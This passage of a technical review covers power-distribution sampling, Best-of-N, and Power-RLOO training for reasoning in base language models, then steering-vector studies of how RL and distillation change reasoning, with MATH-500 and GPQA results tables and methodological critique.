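If the samplers work by finding likely answers, a simpler search should do nearly as well. *Best-of-N* samples N answers independently and returns the one most likely under the base model. Talwar and colleagues used 16 answers at temperature 0.25 and ranked them by either total log-probability or average log-probability per token.

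They also tried selecting while the answers were still being written. Every 64 tokens, this version keeps the four partial answers with the highest total log-probability and copies them to refill the group. It resembles Power-SMC without the weights, so the comparison tests whether the weights matter. These are the MATH-500 scores in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
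|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best of 16, total log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best of 16, average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best of 16, selected during writing | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |

For the base model, Power-SMC gained 7.5 points over low temperature, and selecting among answers as they were being written gained 6.9. Choosing among finished answers by average log-probability gained 4.1 points, and choosing by total log-probability lost half a point. On GPQA, all the methods for this model scored within four points of one another, too close to rank.

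Azizi and colleagues had found a larger advantage for Power-SMC over Best-of-N. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC reached 71.5%, while Best-of-N with 64 ordinary samples reached 67.0%. Their Best-of-N selected only among finished answers, so the two studies largely agree. Much of Power-SMC's lead over ordinary Best-of-N comes from dropping weak partial answers early and using the computation on better ones, which doesn't require the power distribution.

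### Training a model towards the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues then tested what the power distribution would be worth if a model could match it more closely. Their method, *Power-RLOO*, trains the model by RL with the base model's own log-probability as the reward, which makes the power distribution the optimum under a KL penalty. Training minimises

loss = average of [log π(x) − α · log p(x)], over answers x from the trained model π

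This loss equals KL(π ‖ π_α) − log Z. Because log Z does not depend on π, the loss is lowest when π matches the power distribution π_α, and minimizing it does not require computing Z.

The loss is a sum of per-token losses. For each token in an answer, the algorithm adds up the losses from that token onwards and subtracts the average of this total at the same position in the batch's other answers. It then lowers the probability of tokens whose total is above average. RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". REINFORCE is a standard RL algorithm, and "leave-one-out" refers to averaging over the other answers only.

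Both training and sampling use temperature 1/α, so the model starts from low-temperature sampling and has to learn only the look-ahead correction. At the start, a token's penalty is −log S_t, so the first updates favour tokens that lead to more certain continuations. Training raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4, with 200 steps at each stage and 320 answers per step.

Power-RLOO's results differed greatly between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best of any method tested, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 43.6% on MATH-500, three points behind Power-SMC, and its 29.2% on GPQA was no better than low temperature. Talwar and colleagues write that Best-of-N beat Power-RLOO on GPQA, but their scores show Power-RLOO ahead for both models. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is promising, but it comes from one training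 run, and the six-point gain over low temperature on GPQA is only about twelve questions.

For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, training collapsed into very short answers, and no score is reported. The target itself can cause this. Suppose a base model states a bare number 1% of the time, always with the same text, and spreads the other 99% evenly over a million worked solutions. At α = 2, the bare number has weight 0.01² = 0.0001, while all the worked solutions together have weight 1,000,000 × 0.00000099², or about 0.000001. The power distribution would therefore give the bare number 99% of the time. Long solutions can be written in so many ways that each version has a tiny probability, and raising those probabilities to a power leaves the solutions with almost no combined weight.

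The practical samplers avoid this collapse because they do not converge. Instruction tuning gives a model stronger tendencies in answer length, which may be why the two tuned models did not collapse.

The collapse occurred with one base model and one training recipe, so it does not prove that every base model would fail. The loss shows that a model is moving towards the power distribution, but not how far away it still is, because log Z is unknown.

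### Exponents and majority votes

No single exponent can suit every problem, because sharpening helps only where the likely solutions are correct. Ji and colleagues got their best results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at α = 4 or 5 and worse ones at 8. Power-RLOO at α = 1.5 raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH-500 above the original model's at large k, while stronger sharpening lowered it. Mild sharpening can make rare correct solutions easier to find, but strong sharpening removes some of them.

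Models trained to reason can lose accuracy even at settings that help base models. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, low temperature lowered Qwen3-4B's HumanEval score from 46.8% to 40.8%. They suggest that strong sharpening from the first token makes such a model finish its reasoning too soon, which is one reason to raise the exponent gradually. In Ji and colleagues' tests, low temperature lowered the MATH-500 score of the GRPO-trained DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL from 49.2% to 41.2%.

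Sharpening can also interfere with majority voting. Ji and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote over 16 answers per problem, which gave 78.9% on MATH-500. This was above their own sampler's 75.8% and slightly above GRPO's 78.5%. Voting returns the most common final answer, so it depends on how the wrong answers divide as well as on the share of correct ones. In this invented problem, sharpening makes a single answer more accurate but the vote wrong:

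| Final answer | How the base model reaches it | Base model | Sharpened (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Three solutions at 10% each | 30% | 43% |
| One particular wrong answer | One solution at 20% | 20% | 57% |
| Many other wrong answers | Thousands of unlikely solutions | 50% | close to 0% |

A vote over many answers from the base model returns the correct result because no single wrong answer is as common. Sharpening makes the correct result more common, but it makes one wrong answer more common still, so the vote returns that answer instead. A higher pass@1 therefore does not guarantee a more accurate vote.

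Voting can add little to an RL-trained model because many of its sampled answers are the same. When Ji and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 100 MATH-500 problems, 83.3% of the GRPO model's answers were duplicates, compared with 62.5% for their sampler and 58.3% for low temperature. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 49.2% with or without voting.

### What carries the gain

The most direct test of the power distribution against simple selection gives both the same number of tokens. For each question, Zhou and colleagues counted all the tokens that their entropy-jump sampler used, including rejected rewrites. They then let Best-of-N write answers until it had used at least as many, and returned the one with the highest average log-probability. The MATH-500 scores were:

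| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 48.6% | 57.4% |
| Low temperature | 69.5% | 77.6% |
| Best-of-N from ordinary samples | 75.7% | 78.2% |
| Best-of-N from low-temperature samples | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Rewriting at entropy jumps | 78.8% | 80.1% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature accounts for about 21 of the 30 points between the first and last rows. Picking a likely answer from ordinary samples adds another six, and the more elaborate sampler adds three. For Qwen3-8B-Base, low temperature accounts for 20 of the 23 points. The sampler's lead over Best-of-N is statistically significant for both models, but that lead does not necessarily come from the power distribution, because rewriting an answer at its uncertain points is also an efficient way to search for likely answers.

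Most of the gain therefore comes from favouring likely answers, first by sampling each token at low temperature and then by selecting among drafts. But with Qwen3-8B-Base, choosing the likeliest of several low-temperature answers was less accurate than choosing one at random (74.4% against 77.6%), and the same happened on the 2026 AIME (3.1% against 6.2%). The strongest evidence for the power distribution itself is Power-RLOO's result on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. For a base model, no experiment has shown that getting closer to the power distribution improves accuracy more than a better search for likely answers would.

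## Steering a base model with vectors chosen by a reasoning model

Power sampling uses only the base model's own probabilities, whereas Venhoff and colleagues run a reasoning model alongside the base model. In their *hybrid model*, the base model writes the text. Where the two models would continue differently, the hybrid adds a steering vector, chosen using signals from the reasoning model, to the base model's hidden state. The hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap on average when the reasoning model was trained with RL, and about 11% when it was trained by distillation.

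Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They first published the work in October 2025, with a headline figure of 91% and a different steering method. The ICML 2026 version has new vectors, new model pairs and a different conclusion about distillation.

### Sorting sentences into kinds of reasoning

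*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, an earlier paper by the same group, found directions inside reasoning models that control behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. The newer study derives its list of behaviours automatically with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few entries in a dictionary.

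The input is a sentence from a reasoning model's output. Venhoff and colleagues take the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer and average them into a single list of numbers, x. The autoencoder then computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where the matrices W and the offsets b are what it learns. The list z has one number for each dictionary entry. TopK keeps the three largest numbers and sets the others to zero, so the autoencoder must describe every sentence with at most three entries. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. The dictionary has only 5 to 15 entries, so each one comes to stand for a broad kind of sentence. The entry with the largest value gives the sentence its category.

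The training data for the October 2025 version were 430,122 sentences from answers to 12,102 questions in MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many subjects. Some categories, such as statements of legal rules, are therefore useless for mathematics.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a title and description for each category from example sentences. GPT-4.1-mini then graded how reliably it could assign sentences to categories using the descriptions, how well the sentences fitted, and how much the categories overlapped. Venhoff and colleagues used these grades to compare layers and dictionary sizes for each reasoning model. They had also tried measuring overlap by the angle between dictionary entries, but the entries pointed in nearly the same direction in every configuration. The claim that the categories are distinct therefore depends on a language model's judgment of their descriptions.

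The smallest dictionary is for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its five categories are numeric computation, conditional reasoning, restating the problem, recalling facts, and short remarks such as "Hmm" or "Let me think". The dictionary for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, an RL-trained model, has 15 categories, including recalling formulas, breaking a problem into parts, and weighing options.

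### Fitting one vector per category

For each category, the researchers fit one vector that pushes the base model towards the kind of text the reasoning model writes there:

1. The reasoning model answers 9,794 training questions, about half of them from the MATH training set and the rest mostly from broader question sets. Each answer stops after 2,048 tokens at most.
2. The base model reads these answers. At each position, the researchers compare its most likely next token with the token that the reasoning model wrote, and keep the positions where they differ.
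3. The autoencoder assigns a category to each of these positions from the reasoning model's hidden state. No answer contributes more than 64 positions to one category.
4. Training adjusts the vectors so that, at these positions, the base model gives more probability to the reasoning model's token.

If h is the base model's hidden state at a position with category c, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + α(h, c) · V_c

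where V_c is the vector for the category and α is a strength that cannot be negative. The loss at that position is −log p(t | h′), with t the token that the reasoning model wrote. If the base model gives t a probability of 0.3 and steering raises this to 0.6, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51. The researchers average the loss within each category before averaging across categories, so that common categories do not dominate.

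A small neural network computes the strength α from the base model's hidden state and is trained together with the vectors. It can lengthen or shorten a vector but cannot change its direction. For Qwen2.5-32B, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, the 15 vectors contain 76,800 parameters and the network contains about 2.6 million, so the hybrid has far more fitted parameters than the vectors alone.

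Results vary noticeably between training runs, so Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the set that recovered the most of the gap on 788 questions outside the benchmarks. The benchmarks did not influence the selection, but the published figures describe the best of three runs rather than a typical one.

### One sentence through the hybrid

One of the printed solutions answers a MATH-500 problem about the function f(x) = ax² + bx + c. The function stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1, and the question asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|. Qwen2.5-32B writes the solution, with Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B as the reasoning model. Near the start comes the sentence "Let's break down the problem step-by-step." The hybrid would produce it as follows, with the individual tokens and scores supposed for illustration:

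1. Both models read the text so far, which ends with a plan to evaluate f(0), f(1) and f(1/2). The base model's most likely next token is "Step" and the reasoning model's is "Let". This is a disagreement position, so the hybrid steers.
2. The reasoning model's hidden state goes through the autoencoder, which gives a score to each of the 15 categories. "Problem Decomposition" scores highest. The sentence that activated this category most strongly in the training data is almost the same as the one the hybrid is about to write.
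3. The strength network reads the base model's hidden state and sets α. For this pair, α averages about 10 on MATH-500 and varies widely.
4. The hybrid adds α times the "Problem Decomposition" vector to the base model's hidden state. This raises the probability of tokens that open such sentences, and the base model writes "Let".
5. For the rest of the sentence, both models have the same most likely tokens, so the base model writes it without steering.

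In this solution, the hybrid steered about one token in eight, using six categories. It first got a maximum of 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1. These values satisfy the conditions it checked and give 17, which is correct. The base model alone got the problem wrong. But the hybrid's solution does not explain where 8 and −8 came from or prove that no larger value exists. MATH-500 grades only the final answer, so a correct guess gets the same score as a proof.

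The labels in step 2 are probably noisy. The autoencoder learned its categories from averages over whole sentences, but the hybrid applies it to the hidden state at a single token.

### Results for nine pairs

Four of the reasoning models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, which comes from applying RL directly to base models. Four learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B had both supervised training and RL. The table gives the share of tokens that the hybrid steered on MATH-500 and the category it used most often there, with that category's share of the steering:

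| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Categories | Tokens steered | Most frequent category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | RL | 10 | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RL | 10 | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 10 | 5.9% | Announcing the next step of analysis (29%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 15 | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
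| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Distilled | 15 | 12.0% | "Let me" prompts to itself (23%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distilled | 15 | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | Distilled | 5 | 12.9% | Restating the problem (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distilled | 15 | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 10 | 22.7% | Arithmetic (27%) |

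Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 MATH problems found in neither MATH-500 nor the training questions. For the four RL-trained pairs, steering 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap on average.

The results vary widely around that average. For the 7B and 32B pairs, the hybrid recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two MATH sets. The gains from RL matter most in these cases, where larger models are tested on competition mathematics. If 76% is a plain average over four pairs and three benchmarks, the other eight results, all from grade-school problems or the two smallest models, average about 87%.

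The stated figure for the distilled models is 11%, but the four distilled pairs average about 8.5%. The average reaches 10.7% only if it includes QwQ-32B, which Venhoff and colleagues list separately as mixed. The difference is small, but it implies that the QwQ pair recovered roughly 20%.

The placement of QwQ matters more for the RL average. In an earlier abstract for the same conference, Venhoff and colleagues counted five RL-trained and four distilled pairs, evidently grouping QwQ with the RL-trained models. This grouping would lower the RL average from 76% to about 65%. There is good reason to separate QwQ because its training included supervised learning, but the contrast with the distilled models remains either way.

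### The earlier figure of 91%

The pair that recovered roughly 20% in 2026 had supplied the headline of the October 2025 version. These are the MATH-500 scores that Venhoff and colleagues reported then:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
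| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

Qwen2.5-32B appears twice, with base scores four points apart on the same 500 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

Two features help explain the earlier hybrid's higher scores. First, along with the category vector, it added a general *bias vector* that captured what the reasoning model's text had in common across all categories. Second, it tried each vector at several strengths, collected the tokens that the base model would write at each one, and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. It tried six strengths for the 32B models. For the smaller models, it tried 50 combinations of ten strengths and five choices of how much preceding text to steer.

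Venhoff and colleagues describe this search as a safeguard that keeps the text close to what the reasoning model would predict. It also lets the reasoning model choose among the base model's candidate tokens, which mattered for the smaller pairs. With a narrower search, the hybrid's score fell from 68.4% to 64.8% on the 1.5B pair, from 29.6% to 22.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 74.6% to 69.4% on the 14B pair. On the 1.5B and Llama pairs, the hybrid with the narrower search scored lower than the base model alone.

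The same version includes *ablations*, which remove or scramble one part of a system to measure its contribution. They used the QwQ pair on MATH-500:

| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector, and random vectors in place of the category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector, and category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
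| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

Choosing the right vector at the right time matters, and Venhoff and colleagues cite the drop of about seven points in each ablation as evidence. But the bias vector alone, which contains no information about categories, supplied 13.4 of the 21 points the hybrid gained. The three ablations score within a point of one another, which is less than the noise in a score on 500 problems.

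The test with random vectors is also weak. These vectors had a length of one, and the hybrid multiplied them by a strength of at most one. If the trained vectors are much longer, the random ones may have hardly changed the base model's hidden state, and the hybrid would have behaved almost as it did with the bias vector alone. Random vectors as long as the trained ones would be a fairer control.

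The 2026 version fits only the category vectors and the strength network, and drops the bias vector and the search. Its result on the QwQ pair fell from 91% to roughly 20%, which suggests that the bias vector and the search accounted for much of the earlier result. Other things also changed, including the prompt, the training questions and the set of benchmarks in the average, so it is not yet known how much each change contributed to the drop.

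The only outside attempt to repeat the work, Nasvytis's (2025) *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'*, tested the October 2025 version. Nasvytis retrained the vectors for the smallest distilled pair and ran the base, hybrid and reasoning models on 500 GSM8K problems. Using a program that extracted the final number from each answer, Nasvytis got 78.4% for the base model, 59.4% for the hybrid and 70.2% for the reasoning model. The published scores were 83.8% for the base model and 80.8% for the other two.

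The hybrid's 19-point deficit is much larger than the published three-point deficit. Nasvytis suspects that the grading caused the difference, since the original code used GPT-4.1 as a judge by default and his program missed some correct answers in unusual formats. He could not rule out a bug. This was the one pair for which the published hybrid failed to beat its base model on GSM8K, so his result is weak evidence about the RL-trained pairs.

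### Whether RL teaches only "when"

The hybrid runs the reasoning model on every token, and Venhoff and colleagues reasonably argue that this is consistent with the ability already being in the base model. They divide what training adds into mechanisms, which the vectors trigger in the base model, and heuristics, which decide when to trigger them. The reasoning model supplies the heuristics, which they think RL taught it. The hybrid is meant to separate the sources of the gain, not to save compute.

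It is harder to tell whether the reasoning model supplies only heuristics. Venhoff and colleagues argued in 2025 that 15 vectors cannot hold enough information to write suitable text for hundreds of different problems, so the content of the solutions must come from the base model. This is convincing for the vectors, which stay the same from problem to problem, but the order in which the hybrid applies them also carries information. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with 12% of them steered, there are 120 choices among 15 vectors, which could encode up to about 470 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only about ten. The hybrid probably uses very little of this capacity, but the small number of vectors does not by itself show that all the content comes from the base model.

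A disagreement between the two models is itself a hint that the base model's first choice may be wrong. Suppose the base model gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.5 and the right digit 0.4. The reasoning model prefers the right digit, so the hybrid steers there, and almost any push away from the base model's first choice would correct the error. The base model then gets information about how to do the sum as well as when to do one. For ORZ-32B on MATH-500, about half of the steering falls under performing calculations or numeric steps. Random vectors of the right length, applied at the same positions, would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

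The vectors are trained to fit the tokens that the reasoning model writes, so they also carry some content and could give the base model a format or habit it lacked. Zhang and colleagues go further by inserting the RL-trained model's own tokens where the two models differ.

The 2026 version also complicates the comparison by giving the base model and the hybrid only a bare question and the letter "A:", while instructing the reasoning models to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning in the hybrid's answers would have to come from steering. But it also makes the base model look weaker, which widens the gap that steering can close. Given how much Wang and colleagues' base models gained from a change of prompt, some of the 76% may be improvement that a better prompt would have produced without steering. The 2025 version gave its base models a step-by-step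 prompt, which is a stricter baseline.

The main result for the RL-trained pairs still holds. Adding vectors from a fixed set of 10 or 15 to at most one token in eight closed more than half of the gap in most cases, and the base model generated the other tokens without steering. This is good evidence that these base models could already carry out most of the steps their RL-trained versions use. That conclusion fits the small models better than the 7B and 32B ones, for which half of the gap on MATH remains. The remaining gap may reflect skills learned in RL training, or skills the base models already had that a single vector per category fails to bring out.

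### Why distilled models recovered so little

Venhoff and colleagues support their conclusion about distillation with two findings that they call independent. The hybrids for distilled models recovered little of the gap, and the vectors for these models ended training with a far higher loss than those for RL-trained models. Both findings may have the same cause, however, because the hybrids use those vectors. If a vector cannot make the base model favour the reasoning model's tokens, a hybrid that relies on it will do badly.

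One possible cause is that distillation taught the models something new, which no vector could elicit from the base model. Another is that one vector per category is too coarse for this kind of text. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the second explanation, attributing low recovery in Llama-3.1-8B and the 1.5B model to less clean steering directions.

The 2025 results show that recovery for distilled models depends on the method. The 14B and 32B distilled pairs then recovered 58% and 57% on MATH-500, and the 32B pair recovered 81.8% on GSM8K. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that distillation, too, may mainly teach smaller models when to use their reasoning strategies, but the 2026 conclusion is the opposite. The earlier hybrid gave the reasoning model more control over individual tokens, so its high figures may overstate the base model's ability, but the low 2026 figures cannot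 be a fixed property of distillation.

The categories suggest why the vectors for distilled models might work poorly. Sentences from the ORZ models fall into the plain steps of a textbook solution, such as stating a formula, substituting values and announcing the answer. None of their four dictionaries has a category for doubting or rechecking a step. Three of the four distilled models have one, built around phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check", and the fourth has a category for remarks like "Hmm" and "Wait". Kou and colleagues' counts of "wait" showed that base models of the Qwen2.5 generation write almost nothing of this kind. The vectors for distilled models therefore have to make a base model write in an unfamiliar way as well as solve the problem correctly.

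In the 14B distilled pair, 82% of the steering on MATH-500 was for restating the problem and 17% was for remarks such as "Hmm". Nearly all the disagreements that triggered steering were labelled as differences in framing or tone. Better restatements may do little for accuracy, even if the vector works perfectly. Cutting the training answers at 2,048 tokens could add to the imbalance. Distilled models write long answers, and the later parts, which contain more of the checking, may have been cut.

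In *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues used a base model to compute a direction that makes a reasoning model backtrack but does not make the base model itself backtrack.

More flexible methods can rebuild a distilled model from its base. Hu (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the version of it that DeepSeek distilled from R1, keeping the base model's weights fixed and adding a set of learned features at each layer. The features are trained so that the combined model reproduces the distilled model's hidden states and output. If this works where single vectors fail, the information needed is more than one direction per category can carry. Success would not show that the base model already had the skill, since the added features could supply it.

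Other evidence does point to a real difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. Supervised training changed the weights more, particularly in the middle layers, and did more harm to performance outside the training domain. The paper's preliminary interpretation is that RL amplifies existing abilities while supervised training replaces old skills with new ones. Freezing parts of the model to prevent the damage gave mixed results, so the cause remains uncertain.

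If distillation does install new behaviours, they come from DeepSeek-R1, which the distilled models imitate and which learned to reason through RL on a much larger base model. The experiment therefore compares RL on models of up to 32 billion parameters with imitation of a far larger RL-trained model. Testing whether RL at that larger scale also works mainly by reusing old mechanisms would require a hybrid of R1 and its own base model.

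## Backtracking: a direction the base model has but does not act on

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied *backtracking*, in which a model drops its current approach and tries another. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and the version of it that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Venhoff and colleagues' first hybrid had recovered almost none of the gap on this pair. A steering vector computed from the base model's hidden states made the distilled model backtrack more often but did not have this effect on the base model.

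### A vector from two averages

Unlike Venhoff and colleagues' category vectors, the backtracking vector needs no fitting. It is a *difference of means*: the model's average hidden state just before the behaviour occurs, minus its average hidden state in general. Ward and colleagues computed it in four steps:

1. A language model wrote 300 problems in ten categories, and the distilled model answered them.
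2. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the distilled model backtracked.
3. The base model and the distilled model each read these answers, and the researchers recorded their hidden states.
4. For each model separately, they averaged the hidden states shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over the whole data set.

v = mean(states before backtracking) − mean(all states)

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers. If the average before backtracking were (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the overall average were (1.2, 0.5, 1.4), then their difference, v, would be (0.8, 0, −0.4). Steering with strength c adds c·v to the hidden state at every token, so a strength of 4 would add (3.2, 0, −1.6).

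The earlier study, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, took its averages from the backtracking text and the token before it. Ward and colleagues got a stronger effect from a window 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking text, which usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. The model has not yet written "Wait" there, so the vector is less likely to represent only that word.

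Both models read the same text, all written by the distilled model. The base model's vector therefore reflects how the base model represents reasoning it would seldom write itself.

### Two vectors in two models

Ward and colleagues tried vectors from each of the 32 layers. Those from around layer 10 worked best, whichever model they came from. At that layer, the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. These were the effects on the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm":

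| Model that received the vector | Vector from the base model | Vector from the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | Large increase | Increase of similar size |
| Base model | No backtracking | No backtracking |

Other disturbances had weaker effects on the distilled model, including adding its average activation, enlarging its existing activations, and steering with vectors for deduction or for setting up the problem. Random noise still raised the rate of "wait" noticeably while leaving the text coherent, so some of the effect may be a general response to disruption.

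The word count is a rough measure of backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking without steering and 48% at the highest steering strength tested. Some of the extra "waits" may therefore introduce no real change of approach. When the researchers judged the flagged sentences themselves, they counted about 83% as backtracking and found that GPT-4o sometimes labeled such sentences as uncertainty. The count would also miss any change of approach the base model made without using either word.

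### Having a representation and acting on it

The claim that a base model "already has" a reasoning skill can mean that its hidden states represent the relevant situation, or that this information changes what it writes next. In this experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had backtracking only in the first sense. Distillation seems to have taught the model to backtrack in response to a signal it already had. The signal stayed in roughly the same direction because the distilled model started from the base model's weights.

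The first test is easy to pass. A model trained to predict text predicts better if it represents whether an argument is going well, even if it would never write "Wait" itself. Almost any consistent difference between two kinds of text also produces some difference between their average hidden states. The distilled model's response to the base model's version of the direction is more informative.

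Correcting an error is a separate ability from deciding to reconsider. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models their own incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could recognise the error, even during pretraining. The experimenters supplied the "Wait," so the models did not have to decide to reconsider. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that training mostly teaches a model when to use an ability.

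Some base models also reconsider without help. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B occasionally self-reflects on MATH-500, though far less often than a distilled model. Reflective passages were also separable from others in the pretrained model's hidden states. GRPO can reinforce only behavior that appears in the samples, so a base model that never backtracks must learn to do so some other way, such as by imitation.

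Ward and colleagues' reasoning model learned by imitation, so their result is direct evidence about distillation and only suggests how RL might reuse a base model's representations. Some other intervention might still make the base model backtrack, since they tested vectors made from averages and did not train one to produce the behaviour.

### What the direction may stand for

Ward and colleagues conjecture that the vector represents something more abstract than backtracking, and that the two models use it differently. The simplest alternative is that the vector directly favours words such as "wait" or "but". They tested this with the *logit lens*, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and found that the base model's vector did not favour these words. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at producing backtracking.

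The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It was present through much of the distilled model's reasoning, including passages with no change of approach, and some backtracking happened without it. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals together trigger backtracking and that they found one of them. They describe the result as an existence proof from a single reasoning model.

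The more abstract concept may be low confidence. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Each time a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a vector as the difference of means between 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence points. For comparison, they computed a second vector from the difference between final proposals, where the model stops, and earlier ones, where it continues.

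They measured each vector's effect as the distance between steering up and steering down:

| Model | Backtracking probability: confidence vector, stopping vector | Stated confidence: confidence vector, stopping vector |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585, 0.556 | 4.7, 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.645, 0.641 | 4.3, 1.2 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 0.744, 0.814 | 6.1, 0.6 |

The confidence vector controlled backtracking about as well as the vector made to do so, while the stopping vector barely changed stated confidence. A vector that produces backtracking can therefore represent something broader, such as doubt. Cheng and colleagues did not test base models, so we can only guess whether Llama-3.1-8B's direction represents doubt.

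Their results also weaken the case for a link between backtracking and accuracy. Between 84% and 89% of the models' responses contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times before stopping. Steering towards confidence in the middle of a response shortened it by about 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Ward and colleagues measured how often their model backtracked but did not test whether its answers improved. Much of the backtracking that training adds may be rechecking that does not change the answer.

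### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A vector made from averages may fail where a trained one would succeed. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and added one vector after each layer. The vectors started at zero, and RL adjusted them to increase the number of correct answers. Each vector is the same at every token and for every problem. Sinii and colleagues report that the vectors add about 0.0016% to the parameter count of an eight-billion-parameter model, which is roughly 131,000 parameters.

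These are the scores on MATH problems after training on MATH, averaged over eight sampled answers per problem:

| Starting model | Before training | Vectors only | All weights trained | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

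The starting scores are suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B began at 1.1% on GSM8K in this study, whereas Luo and colleagues measured 17.9% with greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and rewarded only correct answers inside a box, so some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer in the required format. The first model's 116% may also reflect a poor full-training run more than the effect of the vectors. Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of training settings, and they attribute such cases to the stabilising effect of training so few parameters.

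A follow-up by much of the same group, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used harder problems and compared vectors at single layers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Version | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, temperature 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| Untrained, greedy decoding | 24.8% | 36% |
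| One vector, last layer | 29.4% | 51% |
| One vector, layer 14 | 40.0% | 87% |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9% | 97% |
| All weights trained | 43.8% | 100% |

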